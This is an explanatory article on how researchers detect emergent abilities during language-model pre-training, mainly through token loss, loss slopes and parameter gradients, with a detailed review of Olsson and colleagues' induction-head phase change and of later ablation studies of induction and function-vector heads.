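# Measuring emergent abilities during pre-training with token loss and gradients

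## Loss, gradients and emergent abilities

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Pre-training is the long first stage of building such a model. Developers run the network over a body of text that often contains hundreds of billions of tokens, and after each batch they adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Abilities such as translation and addition develop during this process without being programmed in, some of them apparently all at once. To find out when an ability develops, developers can pause training and test the model on a task, or they can look at the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, and the gradients of that loss, both of which training already produces.

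### Loss

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to the token that comes next, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, 0.01 gives 4.61, and 1 gives zero. The average loss over three tokens with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.01 is 2.23 nats, and the token at 0.01 contributes about two thirds of it.

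"Loss" on its own now usually means an average over many tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) use it this way in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and they specify when they are reporting loss for particular tokens. "Token loss" below means the loss on one token in one context. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss.

### Checkpoints, seeds and attention heads

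A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to measure things that nobody thought to measure during training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints each: one at initialization, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so neighbouring checkpoints are mostly 2.1 billion tokens apart. A change that happens entirely between two checkpoints will look instantaneous even if it was gradual.

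A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial parameters. Runs that differ only in seed repeat the same experiment, but they are expensive, so many findings about pre-training rest on a single run per model. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pre-training runs to the Pythia suite, bringing it to ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. At every position in the text, a head assigns weights to the earlier positions and carries information forward from those with high weight. The smallest Pythia model has 48 heads (6 layers of 8), and the largest has 1,440 (36 layers of 40). Researchers can sometimes tell what a single head does. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token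 and raises the probability of the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked the formation of induction heads to a visible bump in the loss curve.

### Three derivatives of the loss

Researchers use "gradient", "slope" and "derivative" for three different quantities, and much confusion follows from running them together.

| Quantity | Derivative of the loss with respect to | What stays fixed | Extra cost |
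|---|---|---|---|
| Loss slope | Training steps, or the log of tokens seen | The kind of text | Almost none: subtract logged values |
| Context slope | The log of a token's position in the context | The checkpoint | Forward passes over long texts |
| Parameter gradient | Each of the model's parameters | The checkpoint and the text | A backward pass, about twice the cost of a forward pass |

The loss slope is the steepness of the training curve, and how quickly it flattens depends on whether it is measured per step or per unit of log steps. Kaplan and colleagues fit the curve, after an early transient, with a constant that depends on model size plus a term (2,100/*S*)^0.76, where *S* counts steps at a large batch size. On that formula, the loss falls by 0.000023 nats per step at step 10,000 and by 0.0000004 at step 100,000, so the slope shrinks almost sixtyfold without any distinct event in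 training. Per unit of log steps, it shrinks only about sixfold (from 0.23 to 0.04 nats), so a real change of pace late in training is easier to see on a log axis.

To measure a context slope, a researcher runs one checkpoint on many long texts, without training it further, and averages the token losses separately at each position. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because the model has more preceding text to use. If the loss is 3.0 nats at position 100 and 2.7 at position 1,000, the average context slope is −0.3 nats per tenfold increase in position, or −0.13 per unit of natural log. Olsson and colleagues interpret this slope as how much more a model learns from context when the context length increases by a small percentage.

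In most of machine learning, "gradient" means the parameter gradient, a vector with one entry for every parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when only that parameter changes. For example, if a parameter simply adds to the model's raw score for the correct token, the derivative is the token's probability minus one. When that probability is 0.25, the derivative is −0.75, so raising the parameter by 0.1 should cut the loss by about 0.075 nats (the exact figure is 0.074). Gradients shrink on tokens that the model already predicts well. At a probability of 0.99, the derivative is only −0.01.

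Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model with *N* parameters, excluding embeddings, uses about 2*N* arithmetic operations per token for a forward pass and about 6*N* for a training step. The backward pass accounts for the other 4*N*. *CWM* (2025) explains that this pass needs derivatives with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Training already computes the gradient for the optimizer, but averages it over the batch, which for Pythia is two million tokens. A researcher who wants a single token's gradient has to compute and store it separately. For a model with 70 million parameters, at four bytes per entry, one token's gradient takes 280 megabytes, and 10,000 of them take 2.8 terabytes.

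The parameter gradient is related to the slope of the loss curve because a small update changes a token's loss by approximately the dot product of that token's gradient with the update. A token can therefore have a large gradient and a flat loss curve if the learning rate is tiny or the updates are nearly orthogonal to the gradient.

### Emergence over scale and emergence during training

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This is the standard definition, and it refers to scale, mostly meaning training compute and parameter count, rather than to loss or training time. On a set of arithmetic problems (three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication), OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored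 close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, and then performance jumped at 13 billion parameters. Performance on four- and five-digit addition and subtraction jumped only at 175 billion. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe this definition as the most used in the academic literature, though they would prefer evidence of a new mechanism inside the network to an abrupt curve.

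Each point on Wei and colleagues' curves is a separate model, so the curves show emergence over scale. A developer watching one model train wants to know whether an ability absent at one checkpoint is present at a later one. An ability can emerge in one of these senses without the other. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, in all the models they examined except those with one layer, so the ability is sudden in time but hardly emergent over scale. Biderman and colleagues report a case of emergence in both senses. After step 65,000, in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, task accuracy began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data. This correlation was absent at earlier checkpoints and in most smaller models.

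*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) defines the point of emergence as the earliest training step at which the model's most probable next token is the right answer. Since only checkpoints are available, the paper estimates this point as the midpoint between the first checkpoint that succeeds and the one before it. On one task, all ten seeds learned the answer at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but they could do so at quite different points in training, with larger models learning it earlier on average. Averaging over seeds would hide these differences. If ten runs jump from failure to success at ten different steps, their mean rises in increments of 0.1 and looks gradual.

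### Whether the scoring makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument runs as follows. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is *e* raised to minus the loss, so it rises smoothly too. Now let the test award a point only when all *L* tokens of the answer are right. If the tokens are independent, the probability of a point is the per-token probability raised to the power *L*, and that turns a gentle slope into something like a cliff. For a ten-token answer:

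| Probability of each token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Exact match rises from 0.11 to 0.60 as the per-token success rate goes from 0.8 to 0.95. Between 0.5 and 0.6, it rises by only half a percentage point, which a test of 100 problems has no real chance of detecting. A model in the top row would most likely score zero on such a test, so a small test set makes the early part of the curve look even flatter than it is.

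The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, since one wrong digit makes others more likely. They still tested the argument on real outputs. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the GPT-3 family's performance jumped under exact match, but improved smoothly with model size when they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them. With a larger test set, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed the emergent abilities that others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure would be weaker evidence if most tests used those two scores anyway. Google's LaMDA models provide better evidence, because their jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared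 when the researchers switched to the Brier score. For a two-way choice, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model assigns to the right option.

An abrupt accuracy curve is weak evidence of an abrupt change in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some jumps remain under continuous scoring. Wei and colleagues had raised the concern that scoring might produce the jumps a year before Schaeffer and colleagues, but thought this was at best part of the explanation, because the jump remained on three BIG-Bench tasks under scores that give partial credit. Still, someone who needs a correct sum cannot use an answer with nine of its ten digits correct, so for that person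 the rise in accuracy from 0.11 to 0.60 is real, however smooth the underlying improvement.

### What loss offers, and the question it raises

If all-or-nothing scores hide gradual progress, the obvious remedy is to measure the loss. It is continuous, so it shows an improvement from 0.5 to 0.6 per token that exact match would miss. Training already computes it at every step, and a single forward pass gives a value for each token in a text, with no need to design a test. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on six of their emergent BIG-Bench tasks. In all six, the loss on the correct answers was already improving at model sizes where accuracy was still close to random.

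But a lower loss on the right answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model is better at the task. On the three of those tasks that were multiple-choice, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the wrong answers fell too. They attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. For example, on two questions with two options each, a small model might give the right options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, for an average loss of 2.31 nats. A larger model might give them 0.6 and 0.4, for an average of 0.71. The larger model's loss is less than a third of the small model's, but both get one question out of two. In the real tasks, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply.

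The average loss over ordinary text has the opposite weakness, since it may hardly change when a model gains an ability. Olsson and colleagues remark that the emergence of arithmetic would be "microscopic" on the loss curve. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens falls by 2 nats, the average falls by 0.00002. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that the smooth average is made up of localized drops in the losses of single tokens, scattered across training. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues more generally that validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) shows how much a model improves with more compute, but not which skills it gains or in what order. Whether a change in loss reflects a change in ability therefore depends on which tokens' losses changed, and on whether the model came to favour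 right answers over wrong ones or only spread its probability more evenly.

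## How Olsson and colleagues measured the appearance of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text better, with no change to its parameters. The term has two common meanings. Many researchers use it to mean few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task and the model is tested on the next one. Kaplan and colleagues instead looked at how the loss falls from the start of a text to its end. Olsson and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, chose this broader meaning because it doesn't require anyone to pick a task. They acknowledge that a lower loss late in a text doesn't show which behaviour caused it.

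Olsson and colleagues claim that models acquire most of their in-context learning ability abruptly, early in training, and that induction heads may be the mechanism behind most of it. Loss measurements support the first claim fairly directly, but testing the second requires experiments on the heads themselves.

### The induction circuit

An induction head depends on a second head in an earlier layer. Take a text that contains "Mr Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mr" again, and treat "Dursley" as a single token for now. A head decides where to attend by comparing vectors. The current position supplies a query, each earlier position supplies a key, and the weight is high where the two match. In the first layer, the key at "Dursley" carries no information about the token before it, so a head that searches with "Mr" has no reason to pick out "Dursley". Two heads together solve this:

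1. At the first mention, a "previous-token head" attends from "Dursley" to the token just before it, and adds to the vector at "Dursley" a record that the preceding token was "Mr".
2. At the second "Mr", the induction head, in a later layer, searches for positions whose preceding token was "Mr". The key at "Dursley" now contains that record, so it matches.
3. The induction head copies forward the identity of the token it found, which raises the raw score of "Dursley" as the next token.

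This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A one-layer transformer cannot do it because it has no earlier layer to perform the first step. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

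In a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account in two-layer models. He replaced each head's attention weights with those the theory predicts and measured how much of the head's effect on the loss remained. The previous-token head kept 99% of its effect. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches and to the first token) recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. These rules did not account for the remaining quarter or so of the induction head's effect.

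### Measuring the loss by position

For all their loss measurements, Olsson and colleagues ran every checkpoint of every model on the same 10,000 excerpts, each 512 tokens long, and saved the loss on every token. Averaging over the excerpts at each position gives 512 mean losses per checkpoint.

Olsson and colleagues define the in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. This is negative for any model that benefits from context, but they report it as a positive amount. If the loss is 3.1 nats at position 50 and 2.7 at position 500, the formula gives −0.4, and they would report 0.4 nats of in-context learning. Below, a higher score also means more in-context learning. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token, a model has usually had enough text to establish the language and the kind of document, and the 500th is near the end of the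 excerpt.

Olsson and colleagues also computed the context slope at every position and checkpoint and plotted it as a heat map, because comparing two positions can't show where between them the improvement happens. Early in training, the loss largely stops falling around token 50, but after the transition it continues to fall beyond that point. Positions 50 and 500 are 2.3 units of natural log apart, so a score of 0.4 corresponds to an average context slope of −0.17 nats per unit, and a score of 0.15 to −0.07.

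Averaging by position hides which tokens became easier to predict, so the researchers picked one random token from each of the 10,000 excerpts, the same ones for every model, and represented each checkpoint by its list of 10,000 losses. Two checkpoints with the same average loss can have quite different lists. Twelve small models with 200 checkpoints each gave 2,400 lists, and the researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these lists differed most. Plotting each checkpoint along the first two directions shows a training run as a path, and a sharp turn in the path means that the model has started to improve on a different mix of tokens. The plot omits variation in other directions, so a skill that affects only a few tokens could easily develop without bending the path.

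### Finding the heads

To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues generated sequences of 25 random tokens, repeated each four times, and ran the models on the result. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict the repeats only by looking back at the earlier copies. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token right after the current token's previous occurrence.

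Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write out the formula for a sequence of *L* tokens that occurs twice:

score = (1/*L*) × Σ *α*(*i*, *i* − (*L* − 1)), summed over *i* from *L* + 1 to 2*L*

Here *α*(*i*, *j*) is the weight the head gives to position *j* when the model is at position *i*. With *L* = 25, the token at position 30 is the same as the one at position 5, so the head should attend to position 30 − 24 = 6. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found scores of 0.87 to 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

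Olsson and colleagues use a separate copying score, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure whether a head copies the token it found through prefix matching. Their larger models contained a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores, and a count based on prefix matching alone would wrongly include them.

### The models and the transition

The study covers 34 models, with one training run each. Most are small, with one to six layers, and half of the small designs have only attention layers. The others also have multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. A "full-scale" series runs from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. All models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, so the similar timing across models could partly reflect the shared data. Some small models were trained on a second dataset, of internet books, and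 went through the transition in the same way.

In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score is below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training and reaches roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion, after which it hardly changes. One-layer models never get much in-context learning. In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads shoot up and the path on the principal-component map turns sharply. The average loss curve has a bump, a stretch where the loss falls faster than it did just before. Olsson and colleagues call this window the phase change, and say that it comes perhaps 1–2% of the way through a large model's training. (The loss slopes of small and large models also swap order there, and in the small models the window overlaps with the learning-rate warm-up.)

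The researchers chose the window using the derivative of the in-context learning score, so the score's jump inside it is expected. The finding is that the heads, the loss curve and the map, which they did not use to choose the window, also change there.

The small models have a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, close enough together to show how abrupt the change is. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 each, at doubling intervals. One is at 2.15 billion tokens and, for models that kept the same number of tokens per step, the next is at 4.3 billion, so the window from 2.5 to 5 billion contains a single checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues list this low resolution among their reasons for caution. Newer models have the same problem. According to Aoyama and colleagues, the first checkpoint of the open OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late to capture the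 transition. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that the regular checkpoints of its main runs missed the earliest part of the transition.

The dates themselves are not entirely consistent. The main text gives 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but the section on model details puts the phase change in the small models at approximately 1 to 3 billion, and the paper does not reconcile the two. Neither range would carry over to a different training set-up anyway. Aoyama and colleagues varied the number of sequences per step (*B*) and the context length in tokens (*C*), and found that induction heads start to form after about

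*N* = e^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

tokens of training. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The small models of 2022 used roughly 120 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, for which the formula gives a little under 0.4 billion tokens, earlier than either range. Part of the gap may come from the definition, since Aoyama and colleagues date emergence from the start of the rise in prefix matching, and 8,192 tokens is also a longer context than the ones behind the fit. They repeated six of their set-ups with three seeds each and got tightly clustered dates, so having one run per model is probably not a serious weakness as far as timing goes.

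One likely reason the change is so sudden is that the circuit needs several parts, and each is of little use until the others are in place. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) summarizes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues tested this on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. They identified three parts: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching the query to the key, and copying the label to the output. When they fixed combinations of these parts in their working form from the start of training and let the model learn the rest, the loss fell with little or no sudden drop.

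### Two names in a paragraph of *Harry Potter*

To see what the models had learned, Olsson and colleagues compared token losses from before and after the phase change on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Most of the large changes were on tokens that occur more than once in the passage. For example, "The Dursleys" recurs several times, and the loss on one later occurrence of the last of its four tokens, "leys", drops sharply during the phase change. The loss on the first "Mrs Potter" rises. Both earlier uses of "Mrs" are followed by "Dursley", so a model that copies now gives more probability to the "D" of "Dursley" and less to "Potter".

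The increase in loss is more informative than the decrease. Almost any improvement in the model could make "leys" easier to predict, but copying is one of the few explanations for "Potter" becoming harder to predict at the same time, while the average loss is falling quickly.

The researchers describe this passage as an anecdote and also give a more systematic analysis. For each of the 10,000 sampled tokens, they subtract the loss at the start of the phase change from the loss at the end, then scale the list of differences to length 1. This "before-and-after" vector is the direction in which the model's behaviour moved. They then remove one head from the model, record how each token's loss changes, and take the dot product of these changes with the before-and-after vector. For example, suppose the losses of three tokens changed by −2, +1 and 0 during the phase change. If removing a head changes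 them by +1.8, −0.8 and +0.1, the dot product is −1.97. The original change has length 2.24, so removing the head undoes most of it. In the small models, removing induction heads also gave negative values.

### Changing the architecture

Everything so far is observation, and things that happen together need not cause each other. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form, and checked whether in-context learning moved with them. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key of the position before:

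new *k*ⱼ = σ(*α*) × *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(*α*)) × *k*ⱼ₋₁

The head learns the number *α* during training, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If σ(*α*) is 0.2, the key used at "Dursley" is one-fifth the original key for "Dursley" and four-fifths the key for "Mr". A head whose query matches "Mr" can then attend to "Dursley" directly, without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

If induction heads drive the transition, smeared keys should let a one-layer model go through it and make a two-layer model go through it sooner than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction. With smeared keys, the one-layer model acquired in-context learning, which the ordinary one-layer model never did, and the two-layer model acquired it earlier than the ordinary two-layer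 model. The paper's discussion extends the second result to "two-layer and larger models", but according to its model details, it presents smeared-key models with only one and two layers.

The smeared-key experiment does not isolate induction heads, because smeared keys help any head whose attention to a token should depend on the token before it, whether or not the head then copies anything. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may well use other mechanisms too.

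### Removing heads

Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from ablation, which means removing part of a model to measure what changes. They ran the model once and saved every head's attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the saved weights forced back into place. Later heads therefore attend to the same positions as before and lose only the information the ablated head passed on. As a result, the measurement leaves out a previous-token head's role in directing an induction head to the right place. The method takes a lot of compute because each ablation covers 10,000 excerpts, and ablating all 252 heads in the six small attention-only models at each of 200 checkpoints takes 50,400 ablations.

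In the small attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score. The researchers proposed that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or by copying from the context, so weakening its general knowledge leaves more for copying to contribute.

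Attention-only models suit this method because their output is, up to a rescaling, a sum of one contribution from each head and one term that depends only on the current token. That last term can't produce in-context learning, so the heads must. In models with MLPs, the output is no longer such a sum. An MLP might rely on two heads but work tolerably with either, so that removing one has almost no effect. Removing a head might also disturb an MLP that never used it for anything in particular. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score to removing the others, and Olsson and colleagues do not know why.

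Later ablations in models with MLPs had mixed results. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the top induction head from small open models and compared the damage to copying with the damage from removing 24 random heads. The effect was significant in three models (OPT-125M and Pythia at 160 and 410 million parameters), but weak or non-significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer often did as much harm or more. In the smallest Pythia model, the copying measure fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) cites few-shot experiments by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing a small fraction of the strongest induction heads cut the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

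### How strong the case is

Olsson and colleagues grade their own evidence by type of model. For the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning, the grades are:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and score change together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
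| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Heads that match abstract patterns | None | None | Plausibility |
| Analysis of the circuit | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Extrapolation from small models | None | None | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The weaker claim is that induction heads contribute some of the in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence for it as strong and causal in both kinds of small model, and as medium, correlational and mechanistic in large models. They did not ablate the full-scale models because the compute needed for a complete set of ablations grows faster than the number of parameters.

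The row on abstract patterns refers to a few hand-picked heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. These heads pass the random-token tests for induction, but they also match less literal patterns. One attends to the matching word when the model translates between English, French and German. Another helps with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with about 25% if it spread its attention evenly over four equally common types. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning these heads explain.

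Over 75% of the final in-context learning forms during the phase change, but other mechanisms may form in the same window as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues therefore call it naive to credit induction heads with the full 75%. They worry in particular about a shared cause. The phase change may be the point at which the model learns to compose its layers, so that later heads can use what earlier heads have written. Induction heads would then appear along with any other mechanisms that need two layers, and all of them together would raise the in-context learning score.

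The smeared-key result counts against this explanation in the smallest case. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to compose with, yet it goes through the transition once its keys are smeared. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a compatible result in a two-layer model trained on an artificial labelling task. It reduces the model's behaviour to 19 quantities, three of which grew large during training and together make up an induction head. The drop in loss came from their growth, and the head emerged slightly sooner without the other 16. Neither experiment provides much evidence about a model with hundreds of heads, where Olsson and colleagues think other composed heads may form at the same time and account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

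## What the in-context learning score does and does not measure

The in-context learning score compares the loss at two positions in a text, so it doesn't test few-shot learning directly. Olsson and colleagues link the score to few-shot learning only by remarking that loss correlates on average with performance on few-shot tasks.

That link could be weak, because copying from earlier in the context helps a model predict ordinary text. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training text completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context, so a model can predict many of them by copying. But it can't copy the answer to the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", because "Cairo" doesn't appear there. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*,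 recommend calling the score "token-loss difference" to prevent confusion.

### The same score from different losses

Suppose a small model has an average loss of 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, so its score is 0.4. A larger model with losses of 2.4 and 2.0 also scores 0.4, although it gives the correct token about 1.8 times as much probability (as a geometric mean) at both positions. The larger model also predicts the 50th token better than the small model predicts the 500th.

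A model's score can also rise when the model gets worse. If damage to the small model raises its losses to 3.3 and 2.8, the score rises to 0.5. Something like this may have happened when the score rose after Olsson and colleagues removed heads other than induction heads from their small attention-only models.

This arithmetic matters for the strangest result in the original study. After the phase change, the score is roughly 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, and it stays there for the rest of training. This is strange because larger models and longer training usually improve performance. Olsson and colleagues checked whether their choice of positions was responsible by comparing the loss at the last position in the context, 8,192, with the loss at various earlier positions. The results still differed only slightly between models, and for some choices the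 small models scored slightly better.

Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score cancels it out. The difference between two models' scores equals the larger model's lead at token 500 minus its lead at token 50, so if the lead is 0.6 nats at both, the scores are equal. This doesn't explain why the lead is the same at both positions, which is equivalent to the scores being equal.

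It is less clear why large models stop pulling ahead. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models know more about the world and so need less context before they predict well. Around token 100, small models improve slightly faster, perhaps because they are picking up easy information that large models extracted much earlier. Reducing the loss by a further 0.4 nats is probably harder when it starts lower, so large models may be doing more sophisticated in-context learning for the same score. But nobody has explained why the extra ability and the extra difficulty should balance so closely. Olsson and colleagues call the constant score "strange" rather than "shocking", and also consider that context and general knowledge may supply mostly different information, in which case the remaining gains wouldn't get harder.

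A flat score therefore can't show that the mechanism behind it has stayed the same. Olsson and colleagues accept this, and consider their case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training. Anyone comparing checkpoints or models should look at both losses as well as the difference.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt tested whether few-shot learning depends more on induction heads or function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact representation of a task that researchers extract from the outputs of certain attention heads. Adding it to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

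To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over correct prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then shuffle the answers, so that a prompt might contain "Greece: Beijing", and run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing the head's output with the average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer. For example, if the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.15 after the substitution, the head scores 0.10.

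Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the measures are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. An experiment that removes many induction heads will therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

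Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads, replacing each one's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. At first they ignored the overlap. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads hurt it most. They then repeated the experiment but spared the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did a lot. (In the smallest model, the two kinds had similar effects.)

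Unlike few-shot accuracy, the in-context learning score depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. The gap between the two kinds of head shrank as models grew, so it is unclear whether induction heads dominate the score at much larger sizes. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect on the score than removing random heads. That fits poorly with Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads produce almost all of the score in small attention-only models. However, Yin and Steinhardt's models have MLPs, and their experiment did not remove heads that belonged to both kinds.

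A defender of the induction-head account can object to sparing those heads. A head that passes the random-token test is an induction head by Olsson and colleagues' definition, even if it also carries a function vector, and the second experiment spares the strongest heads that do both. But this doesn't explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did serious damage. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar mixture in GPT-J. The heads with the largest effect attended mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might, but several showed no induction pattern on random tokens.

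Another defence is to widen the definition of induction. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe "concept-level" induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word instead of one token at a time. These heads handle word-level translation, while token-level heads are needed for copying nonsense. Removing the token-level heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied verbatim. This supports the idea that induction in a broad sense matters for few-shot learning, but the heads responsible may not be the ones that a test on random tokens would find.

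The account fits tasks closer to pattern completion better. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Across eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* found a positive correlation (0.57) between the strength of a model's best induction head and its gain from context, but with so few models the correlation was not statistically significant.

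The best argument for the in-context learning score is that it may start to rise at the same time as few-shot accuracy. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy starts to rise around step 1,000 of 143,000 (2 billion tokens), at about the same time as induction heads appear. Function-vector heads appear only at about step 16,000 (34 billion tokens), and accuracy keeps improving until the end of training. The score and accuracy may therefore diverge later, once the score levels off. These steps are approximate because Yin and Steinhardt looked at only eight checkpoints.

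Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. They conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. On this view, the phase change could help few-shot learning develop even if different heads later carry it out. The conjecture does not account for the function-vector heads whose induction scores are low throughout. Alternatively, the changing heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. But then heads that carry function vectors without doing induction should matter less than they do. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

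### Training without a reward for copying

In a closely related experiment, Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each on 41.7 billion tokens, using the Pythia configuration. They trained one normally. For the other, they excluded from the training loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the context. For example, when "Mr Dursley" appears a second time, "Dursley" stays in the model's input, but the loss doesn't include the model's prediction of it. They call the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

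More direct attempts to prevent copying had failed. When the researchers penalized the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual one, so a model with low prefix-matching scores may still be copying. When they reset strong induction heads to fresh parameters, a smaller model formed about three times as many strong induction heads as usual.

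Changing the loss worked much better:

| Measure | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with prefix-matching scores above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| In-context learning score during training | Jumps suddenly | Gets worse |
| Few-shot accuracy, 34 tasks that require new answers | 20.6% | 19.5% |
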